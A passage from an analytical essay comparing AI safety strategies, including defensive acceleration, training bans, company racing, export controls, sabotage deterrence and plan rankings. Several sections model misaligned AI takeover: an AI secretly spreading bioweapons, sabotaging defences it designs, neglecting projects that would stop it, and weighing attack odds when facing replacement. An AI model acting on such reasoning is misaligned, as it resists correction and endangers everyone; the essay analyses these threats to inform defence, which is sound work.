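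A month earlier, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) had reported no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws. Criminals were doing well enough with flaws that had been public for years. This is reassuring about how attackers were using AI at the time, but if owners leave known flaws unpatched for years, an AI that finds more flaws won't help them much.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations' slow adoption of AI to limit its harms, but slow adoption also delays defences, and criminal gangs don't need anyone's approval to try a new tool. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks and proposed tracking its pace. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky report that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical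 infrastructure, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks.

In computer security, it's plausible that defence will eventually take fewer resources than attack. It's less plausible that defenders will get a long enough head start, because six months is enough only for organisations that already install fixes promptly.

### Biology

Barnett and Scher of MIRI doubt that defences could keep up with biological weapons made with AI's help. Attack is probably easier here, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to protect billions of people from pathogens nobody has seen before. Vaccines also take longer to reach people than software fixes, which can go out worldwide in hours, because vaccines have to be tested, manufactured and administered.

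Buterin's reply relies on defences that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. A good air filter removes most airborne particles whether they carry measles or something new. *My response to AI 2027* gives rough figures for how much several measures might reduce the spread of an airborne disease:

Cleaner air: 4 times less transmission

Infected people learn at once that they should stay at home: 3 times less

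Stronger immune defences in the nose and lungs: 1.5 times less

Together: 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18 times less

Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Cutting that by a factor of 18 would bring it to 1 or below, so outbreaks would usually die out. But Buterin's figures are illustrative guesses, and he assumes that nearly everyone has the protection.

Suppose instead that only half of transmission happens in places with clean air. Clean air still cuts transmission fourfold there, so 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 62.5% of the original transmission remains. That reduces the overall spread by a factor of only 1.6, and all three measures together reduce it by a factor of about 7. This would still stop a disease like the original strain of Covid-19, in which each case infected about three people, but a weapon as contagious as measles would keep spreading, with each case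 infecting about two others.

Early detection matters most against a weapon that spreads without symptoms. If people don't learn they're infected, the combined reduction falls from about 7 to 2.4, and even an outbreak of something only as contagious as early Covid-19 would keep growing. Standard PCR tests detect only known genetic sequences, so they can't find an unknown virus. Buterin therefore wants sensors that read any viral sequence in the environment. Protective masks are a fallback if the other measures fail, and they also work against unidentified airborne pathogens.

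Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop attackers earlier, by screening people who buy the materials and equipment for making pathogens. They argue that these controls work whether or not an attacker used AI, and that biological terrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. Screening is useful whichever view is right, but it does not stop an attacker who finds a supplier that doesn't screen its buyers.

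Cleaner indoor air and better pathogen detection could make biology much less favourable to attackers than MIRI fears. But the equipment would have to go into millions of buildings, and installing it would probably take until after 2027 even if work started now.

### Who pays

A building's owner pays for an air filter, but much of the benefit goes to people whom the building's visitors would otherwise have infected. Markets tend to provide too little of such goods. Buterin points out that d/acc makes the problem worse, because a project that avoids central control also gives up many of the usual ways to charge for its work. Balvi, which funds research on airborne disease and requires the results to be open source, got its money from a windfall of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency.

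The OpenAI Foundation has since committed a larger sum, $25 billion, to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That is a huge sum for research or early-warning systems, but it is only about $3 per person worldwide, far too little to improve the air in most buildings. Governments would have to pay for much of the rest or require building owners to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments have long been accused of spending far too little on preventing pandemics.

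Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubts that people will build defences in time even when they could. In a forum discussion of Buterin's reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. This would have been a fairly modest project, but nobody had done it before the harm occurred.

### A system far ahead of its defenders

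The strategy is much weaker against a misaligned AI far more capable than the people and machines defending against it, because it could look for whatever they had overlooked. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, such an AI secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's cities, then triggers them all at once.

Buterin objects that only the attacker gets much stronger in this scenario. It includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so people should also have far better protection against disease by then. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit filters and sensors in buildings.

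Demski replied in the same discussion that in *AI 2027* the best AIs are all on the same side. Those AIs would also design the filters, sensors and vaccines, and they could do it badly on purpose. Having more AI companies might not help, since they train their models with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about Buterin's proposal to give people personal AIs that protect them from manipulation. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

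Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He suggests asking human experts for their 50 best ideas for defences and comparing them with the AI's list. If the AI has left out an excellent idea, its developers have some reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that the developers would agree on what the omission meant. He thinks an AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it.

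Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how far aligned AIs can safely fall behind. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind would lose, and he expects aligning a system to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay matters little if a takeover depends on factories and other equipment that take years to build. His argument is stronger for an AI that needs physical force than for one that has already persuaded its developer and the government to trust it.

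Buterin answers that defenders may only need to make an attack risky enough to deter it, though he doesn't claim they would win such a war. Suppose an AI values its current position at 60 and control of the world at 100, and would lose everything if it tried to take over and failed. It gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60%, so defences that cut the chance from 99% to 50% would prevent the attack. But if it expects its developer to replace it soon, it might value its position at only 5, and then even a 6% chance of success would make an attack worthwhile.

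Buterin says that defence can work only if the AI does not control every local security force, cannot hack all of the world's defences at once, and does not dominate information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He concludes that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants AI abilities to spread widely and superintelligence to arrive more slowly. Kokotajlo agrees that building a single dominant AI is risky and that a later arrival would leave more room for defence, but he thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned in any case. Against superintelligence, then, defensive acceleration still depends on either a slowdown or successful alignment.

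### How much survives in other futures

Defensive acceleration depends less on a particular AI future than most of the other strategies do. An air filter works in one building even if nobody else installs one. If dangerous AI never arrives, cleaner air still prevents ordinary infections and patched software keeps out ordinary thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures such as early-warning systems and stronger defences against known risks "no regret" policies because they help whatever AI turns out to be. They make an exception for promoting open models and wide access to AI, which could leave a superintelligence harder to control.

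Alignment research would prevent far more harm if it succeeded, but it might fail, while many of these defences already work and mainly need money and installation. The defences would help most if people with dangerous tools were the main threat and society had several years to prepare. In the worst future, where a misaligned system is far ahead of everyone resisting it, they might only make its takeover slower and messier.

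## How a strategy can do harm outside its favoured future

Some strategies waste only money or time if the future they were designed for doesn't arrive. Air filters may turn out not to be needed, for example, or a theory of agents may be finished only after the agents have been built. Other strategies can leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried them. An interpretability scan that misses a model's hidden aims can lead a developer to trust a model that shouldn't be trusted. The more serious cases involve strategies that change how fast AI develops or who controls it.

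### What builds up during a ban

Suppose governments ban the training of more capable models for two years and leave everything else alone. Companies keep buying chips, and researchers keep looking for better algorithms. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective computing power, which counts both how many operations a developer can perform and how much each one achieves:

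Chips over two years: 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25-fold

Algorithms over two years: 6 × 6 = 36-fold

Effective computing power when the ban ends: 6.25 × 36 = 225-fold

| What happens during the two-year ban | Chips | Algorithms | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research both continue as before | 6.25 | 36 | 225-fold |
| Research slows to a total gain of 6 | 6.25 | 6 | about 38-fold |
| Chips are frozen, research continues as before | 1 | 36 | 36-fold |
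| Chips and research are both frozen | 1 | 1 | none |

Freezing the chips completely has about the same effect as reducing the research gains to one ordinary year's worth. This is a difficulty for governments because chips are much easier to count than ideas.

These figures are rough. A real ban would probably slow both trends, because companies that can't sell better models have less reason to buy chips, and researchers can't test some ideas without large training runs. The estimate for algorithms is also uncertain, and at the threefold rate that MIRI's treaty drafters use, the first jump would be about 56-fold. You's figure covers only new chips, but Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the total stock grew by a similar factor, 2.6. The calculation also assumes that developers devote the same share of their chips to the largest run. A model trained with 225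 times the computing power would not be 225 times as capable.

Without the ban, the same growth would have happened gradually over two years. At Anthropic's recent pace of one Opus version every two months, its researchers would have tested about 12 versions in that time. After the ban, they would go straight from the first version to roughly the thirteenth. This jump is worst for anyone relying on trial and correction, which depends on each generation resembling the one before. The ban might also have delayed dangerous AI by much less than two years.

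Delaying a pretraining run can gain little time if research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) models Anthropic's decision to delay its next run by about six weeks and finds that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research gains more time because it slows the research itself. If Anthropic kept up this wait throughout the acceleration, the model predicts a delay of about two weeks for a superhuman AI researcher and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, far less than the 12 to 18 months obtained by adding up the waits over six generations.

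The best response to the overhang is to restrict research and chips along with training, as MIRI proposes, and then to lift the ban gradually. If a regulator tripled the permitted size of training runs every three months, five increases would cover the 225-fold jump, and researchers would have 15 months to study the models in between. But this requires a regulator that still has its powers when the ban ends. If a treaty collapsed or a new government repealed the ban, the restrictions would end all at once. In that case, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's new data centres.

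### Joining the race to make it safer

Anthropic's founders thought they could make the whole industry safer by competing in it. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes how this "race to the top" works. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, but he accepts that leading also speeds everyone up.

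Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, because he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote in a public thread that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will be responsible. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pressing on.

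Some people still at Anthropic partly agreed. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes the charge in more detail. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before writing the letter. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese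 developers better models to copy through distillation (training one model on another's output), and making OpenAI and Google concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

Zarkesh worries even more that the strategy damages trust between companies. Anthropic can justify its speed only if its rivals are less responsible, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. That makes it harder to agree on a slower pace, because any agreement will leave some matters to judgement, so every company will need to believe that the others are acting in good faith. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses an olive branch and predicts reasonable arguments against almost any way of pacing the industry. In early December Anthropic published Claude's losses in return, but argued against a limit based on loss. Its arguments were good, as Zarkesh had predicted, so readers can infer little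 from them about its motives.

All this evidence is testimony from people who left because they disliked the strategy. Those who stay have money and reputations that depend on the opposite view, so neither group is neutral. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic sped up the field, and its researchers would presumably have worked on AI elsewhere if it had never existed.

The timing of the acceleration also matters. If one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, as Amodei believes, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by a year has done a lot of damage. But if he is also right that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, reaching useful models sooner did little harm, provided that researchers then had as long to study them. This is a fair defence of speed in Anthropic's early years, but not in 2026, when the models are informative and each month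 of acceleration leaves researchers a month less to study them.

Joining the AI race as a careful company, as Anthropic has done, does the most good if alignment is tractable and the company can change how its rivals behave. If alignment is too hard to solve in the time available, being careful achieves little, and speeding up the race only does harm. If the rivals are already about as careful, Anthropic mainly adds another competitor.

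OpenAI argues instead that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. Nolan reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated this in September while supporting a slower pace and binding rules for all companies. Executives at both companies add that stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better. The cheating rates Gray Swan measured give this some support, but the executives concede that the consequences are worse when a strong model goes wrong.

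In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asks staff to stop contributing to the race. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim, made by each company and by the United States, that it has to win the race because only it can be trusted.

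His appeal could also do harm if the most cautious employees leave and the companies replace them easily, because the models would arrive just as soon, with fewer people inside to object. Bengio would like some of them to join LawZero, his nonprofit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design, so the appeal also helps him recruit. The case for leaving is strongest for people who have something useful to do outside and whose present work mainly speeds up AI development. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes one such move, to METR. Benton thinks that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

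### Seeking a national lead

Countries can make the same argument as companies. If the United States is well ahead of China, it can slow down near the most dangerous stage without an authoritarian government getting there first.

Export controls are the mildest way to seek such a lead. The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips, and of the machines for making them, to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Unreleased American models are further ahead, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

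Smugglers also evade the controls. In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Those hidden chips would make a later agreement harder to verify.

Whether the chip controls do harm depends largely on how China's leaders interpret them. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating with China on safety, so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. An official in Beijing sees a rival that withholds chips, says AI will decide the balance of power and promises to use its advantage responsibly. A country that intended to dominate could do the same. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Bauschard also asks why anyone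 should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

One argument for export controls is that a government can lift them quickly and could offer to do so as part of a deal. But it can't undo the work that Chinese companies have done in the meantime to make their own chips.

A government-led project would go further by combining the leading companies' researchers and computers under military-grade security and trying to build superintelligence first. This would end the race between American companies, and without domestic rivals the government could use the project's lead to work on safety if it chose to. But the project would also look like a bid for supremacy. A rival country can't tell from satellite photographs of data centres whether the project will stop to make its systems safe, or what the government will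 do with them afterwards. If the rival assumes the worst, it will hurry, which will shrink the lead that was supposed to give the project time for safety work.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state facing such a project would sabotage it before it succeeded, and that every major power therefore has a reason to hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would first spy on its rivals' projects. If one seemed close to a dangerous advantage, the state could secretly corrupt the training run, then openly attack the project's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain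 in advance what they would do at each stage, and to build data centres far from cities.

Nuclear deterrence relies on events that are hard to mistake, such as a missile launch. The start of recursive self-improvement is much less visible. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only roughly, even with the company's cooperation, and a foreign spy would usually know less.

Suppose that a rival runs 40 ordinary large projects and one real bid for supremacy. The watching state's intelligence service recognises a real bid 90% of the time and misjudges an ordinary project 5% of the time. These numbers are invented. Then:

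Expected false alarms: 40 × 0.05 = 2

Expected true alarms: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

About seven alarms in ten are false. A state that attacks after every alarm will mostly destroy harmless projects, and one that waits to be sure may act too late if progress takes only weeks. The threat of attack also encourages developers to hide their work, which makes the next alarm less reliable.

A defender of deterrence can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so clear rules are better than none. The early stages are also fairly mild. If a false alarm leads a state to spoil one training run, the victim loses weeks and money but no lives. But an operator who finds a corrupted run can't tell whether the attacker means to stop there.

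The AI Futures Project would try another signal first. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. The United States should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. Mowshowitz sums up this fallback, the group's Plan B, as fighting China to gain time, including by sabotage. A pause is a more believable sign of good intentions than a speech because the country has to give something up. But a rival could still mistake it for weakness or use it to catch up.

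### Putting control in fewer hands

Most plans for preventing misuse reduce the number of people who can build or run the most dangerous systems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every organisation with such a system has an independent 1% chance each year of misusing it catastrophically:

With 100 organisations: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% a year

With 3 organisations: 1 − 0.99³ = 3% a year

Licensing that reduced the number of organisations with similar AI systems from 100 to 3 would cut the annual chance of misuse about 21-fold. But if one of 100 organisations attacks, the other 99 can help to resist. With only three, there may be nobody strong enough to stop an attacker, and it might keep its power permanently. If that makes misuse more than 21 times as harmful, licensing increases the expected harm. The outcome depends on the character of the few licence holders and of the officials who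 issue the licences.

A licensing agency is safer in this respect than a central project, because it can block AI systems but has none of its own to use. An official who abused the agency's power could ruin a company or protect a friend's, but one who controlled the only superintelligence could do almost anything, including cancel the next election.

Amodei wants the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocks a model, so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power to block models but doesn't expect any procedure to end disputes over its use, because nobody can yet assess the models' risks well enough to settle them. Lifland sees many large problems with government blocking but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

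The best reply to people who oppose AI regulation in the name of liberty is that power over AI is already concentrated. Coxon objects to a private company launching humanity's "endgame" from its internal chat, and Karpf objects to Amodei setting the pace. Giving a government the power to stop a few executives spreads control more widely than it is spread now, but giving it their models as well concentrates control further. Governments can also limit the danger by dividing the authority, for example by letting independent testers assess a model, an agency decide and a court review the decision. Each extra body takes time, though, and a fast enough takeoff may leave little of it.

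### Who loses, and whether the step can be undone

Before a plan's supporters adopt it, they should suppose that the assumption they rely on most is false. They should then ask who would be worse off, by how much, and whether anyone could undo the plan's effects.

| Step | Key assumption | Who is worse off if it is false | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Rivals won't use the time to pull ahead | Mainly the company that waits | Yes, at once |
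| A two-year training ban that leaves research free | The ban ends gradually | Everyone, because of the sudden jump | The ban can, but the stored-up advances remain |
| Joining the race to influence it | Rivals copy the company's caution | Everyone, because dangerous AI arrives sooner | A company can stop, but its rivals keep what they learned from it |
| Sabotaging a foreign project | The project really was a bid for supremacy | The project's owner first, and both countries if it retaliates | The owner can rebuild the data centre, but trust takes longer |
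| A central government project | Those in charge can be trusted | Everyone outside it | Only while somebody can still overrule them |

Being able to undo a step is worth a lot. Take the invented strategy that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points in its favoured future and adds 5 points everywhere else. It is worth adopting only if the favoured future has a probability above about 14%. Now suppose that the 5 points build up evenly over five years, and that people can recognise the mistake and reverse it after one. The loss falls to 1 point, and the strategy is worth adopting whenever the probability is above about 3%:

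30*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 1 ÷ 31

A mistaken step can be reversed only if somebody notices the mistake, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to discover what their own agents had done. Somebody must also be willing to reverse it, and by then a new agency's staff, a protected company's shareholders or a national project's generals will have an interest in keeping it. Setting an expiry date at the start avoids an argument over whether to reverse the step, but if research has continued during a training ban, AI capabilities will jump when the ban expires.

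## Which plan fits which future, and what a mix of plans can cover

Some steps are very hard to undo, so people need to know which futures a plan suits before they adopt it. Several groups have tried to match plans to futures, and their answers differ partly because they divide the futures differently.

### Plans matched to difficulty and time

Convergence Analysis compares three strategies that governments could follow. Under cooperative development, laws and international agreements favour trustworthy developers, who use their advantage to build defences against dangerous AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States or its allies take control of the leading companies and try to build powerful AI first. Under a global moratorium, governments stop AI development above a certain capability level. The analysts drew these strategies from the governance literature and discussions with experts,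 then judged which was best for each combination of alignment difficulty and time remaining.

| Time until AI can fully replace a remote worker | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 years | Possibly a moratorium | Possibly a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
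| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development, with more than ordinary regulation | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the top row of the table applies. But the analysts assumed that all three strategies were feasible, and they think a moratorium is the one governments are least likely to adopt. A short deadline makes a moratorium both more desirable and harder to arrange. The table therefore shows which strategy would be best if it were feasible, but someone choosing what to work on also needs to know how likely each one is to succeed.

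The strategies also leave different options open. Governments that begin with cooperative development can switch to either of the other two, but a country that has raced for supremacy will have damaged the trust it needs for a treaty.

### Plans matched to political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by the political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives researchers about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, then hands that work over to AIs, perhaps in a "janky" way. In Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on safety, with little computing power, and in Plan E hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk.

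Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, has a similar set of plans. In its Plan B, the United States merges its leading laboratories into one project under the president and sabotages China's. In Plan C, the leading company slows down for at least a month, and a variant, C+, adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety.

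*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives Eli Lifland's estimates of how each plan would turn out if governments attempted it from early 2029. The last column shows how likely five of the scenario's authors think each plan is to happen, as a range.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
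|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: spend the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely.

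The estimates of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover range from 10% to 55% under Plan D, the race, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A, the slowdown. Kokotajlo gives the 10%, so he must think that moving from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance by about 60 points or more. Greenblatt gives the 55%, so he must think the move would raise it by at most about 26 points. People who expect alignment to be hard have a much stronger reason to hold out for an international deal.

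Even under Plan A, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 30 points higher than the chance of reaching a great future. One reason is that an aligned AI could help a president or a company's chief executive become a dictator. The six conditions don't cover this danger, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with someone who wants to be a dictator.

One of the scenario's authors estimates a 35 to 40% chance that a Plan A deal collapses or is badly weakened within five years. If that rate continued, the deal would have a 32 to 39% chance of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040.

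### Policies tested against several futures

Another approach is to look for policies that do well whatever happens. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this for the European Union in *AI Preparedness*, which uses five futures: progress slows, a few companies dominate, the United States and China compete, a serious incident leads to cooperation, or AI automates its own research. Evaluators scored more than forty policies for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across these futures. They also voted for their ten favourites, and CFG kept the best twenty.

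The test was about Europe's strategic position, and safety was only part of that. The twenty policies include a single European capital market and more computing centres, and those centres would add to what had to be shut down if governments agreed on a halt. CFG warns that the policies work as a system and that "partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results". So the package may suit many futures and still fail if governments adopt only part of it. Partial adoption is quite likely, since CFG rates the capital market, one of its six most urgent measures, as politically hard to achieve.

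The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British officials can use to test their policies. It does not rate policies, and it deliberately gives no probabilities for the futures. For the first version, the office took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

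If scenarios come without probabilities, officials may give them equal weight. Only one of the five has AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, along with severe risks from misaligned systems. Equal weights would give that scenario a 20% chance by 2030. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project considers comparable AI much more likely than that and expects it sooner.

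### Plans with many conditions and plans with many routes

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, thinks most plans are too narrow. Step 1 works only under condition A, step 2 needs condition B, step 3 needs condition C, and the plan fails if any of these is false. He considers the 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind the best from any frontier company, but he counts eight conditions in it and says there are many more. If the eight are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is:

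0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Dickens would rather have several routes, any one of which would be enough. With three independent routes that each have a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

So three plans that would each probably fail can be better than one plan whose every step would probably succeed.

DeepMind's plan covers more than one possible future. Developers would use an early AI to help align later ones. Dickens notes that this could work if they manage to align the early AI, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if it is useful without being aligned. The plan could also work through its second line of defence, which is to restrict and monitor the model.

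In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply similar reasoning to humanity's overall chances of survival. People survive if AI research hits a scientific barrier, if the world bans dangerous AI, if powerful AI has goals that let humans live, or if people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals don't. Disaster happens only if none of these conditions holds.

The holes line up when several routes rely on the same assumption. Suppose that all three of the 40% routes need something that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each route works 80% of the time if it is. The chance that at least one works is then:

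0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 50%

Each route is as likely to work as before, but with all three, the chance that at least one works is only 10 points higher than with a single route. A fourth route of the same kind would add about 0.3 points, and no number of them could raise the total above 50%. A plan with only a 20% chance of working would add about 10 points if it didn't need the shared assumption.

The same kind of link helps a plan with many conditions. If DeepMind's eight conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that they all hold could be from 43% to 90%.

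### The strategies against the six conditions

In the table below, "needs" means a strategy loses most of its value if the condition is false, and "tolerates" means it keeps most of its value. "Harmful" means the strategy can leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. The ratings are the author's synthesis of the evidence for each strategy.

| Strategy | Alignment is tractable | Several years remain | Dangers are gradual and visible | Companies and states can coordinate | Defence can keep up with attack | Today's kind of AI is the kind that matters |
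|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and correction | Harmful if false | Needs | Harmful if false | Tolerates | Tolerates | Needs |
| Interpretability | Tolerates moderate difficulty; harmful if models evade the tools | Needs | Tolerates | Tolerates | Tolerates | Needs |
| Company thresholds | Needs | Needs | Needs | Needs | Tolerates | Tolerates |
| Legislation | Tolerates | Needs | Needs | Tolerates | Tolerates | Needs, if compute is the trigger |
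| Global halt | Harmful if true | Needs | Needs | Harmful if the halt collapses | Tolerates | Needs |
| Negotiated slowdown | Needs | Needs | Needs | Harmful if the deal collapses | Tolerates | Needs |
| Agent foundations | Tolerates | Needs | Tolerates | Needs | Tolerates | Tolerates |
| Defensive acceleration | Needs, against superintelligence | Needs | Needs | Tolerates | Needs; spreading open models is harmful if false | Tolerates |

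Counting cells isn't enough to rank the strategies. Agent foundations can still work with four conditions false, more than any other strategy, but too little time is enough to make it useless. The halt is unusual because good news about alignment can make it harmful.

### Assumptions that several strategies share

All eight strategies need time, so even someone who supported all of them would be badly exposed if dangerous AI arrived in 2027, though defences already in place would help a little. Delay is therefore more valuable than it looks when judged alone, because it can improve the chances of every other strategy, as long as it doesn't end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

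Halts, slowdowns, laws with compute thresholds, export controls on chips and threats to sabotage a rival's data centres all depend on frontier AI needing large, visible computing facilities. This is still a good assumption. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that owners could declare, and expects verification equipment to add only 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new one. But if somebody discovered how to train dangerous AI on a few hundred chips, all five measures would fail. A campaigner who wants a treaty could not rely on a compute-based law as a fallback in that case.

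Trial and correction, the later stages of Plan A and the newer theory projects also assume that AI assistants will be honest, because they all expect AI to do much of the alignment research. If AIs can mislead the people checking that research, ten extra years of it will help much less than expected.

One event can also defeat several strategies. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would rule out any deliberate halt or slowdown for years to come, and American politicians would find it harder to restrain the country's AI companies. The war would also cut off the main source of new AI chips, which might slow AI development anyway.

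### Measures that help in most futures

Some measures are useful under nearly every strategy. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's September summary for policymakers recommended more transparency from AI companies, more AI experts in government, tracking computing power, and research on verification. CFG's twenty policies include hiring experts at close to industry pay, funding safety research, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and developing verification equipment that Europe could offer as a neutral broker.

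Both lists include expertise and verification, although the groups had different aims. The lists weren't fully independent, because CFG gathered informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while building its futures. But there are reasons to hire experts regardless of that agreement, since a regulator reading a safety report, an inspector checking a treaty and a minister responding to an attack all need people who understand the models.

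Whistleblower protection is similarly useful, because a company rule, a law and a treaty all need somebody to report violations. Export controls are less dependable. Kokotajlo's list of near-term steps includes either enforcing them or repealing them, which makes sense because smuggled chips would complicate a treaty.

### Whether to specialise or spread out

Card players who are losing sometimes "play to their outs" by working out which cards could still save them and playing as if one of those cards will come. The argument for doing this in AI safety is that effort matters only where it can change the outcome. Suppose someone thinks alignment will either succeed without extra help or be impossible without a halt. They should work on a halt even if one is unlikely, because nothing else would make a difference.

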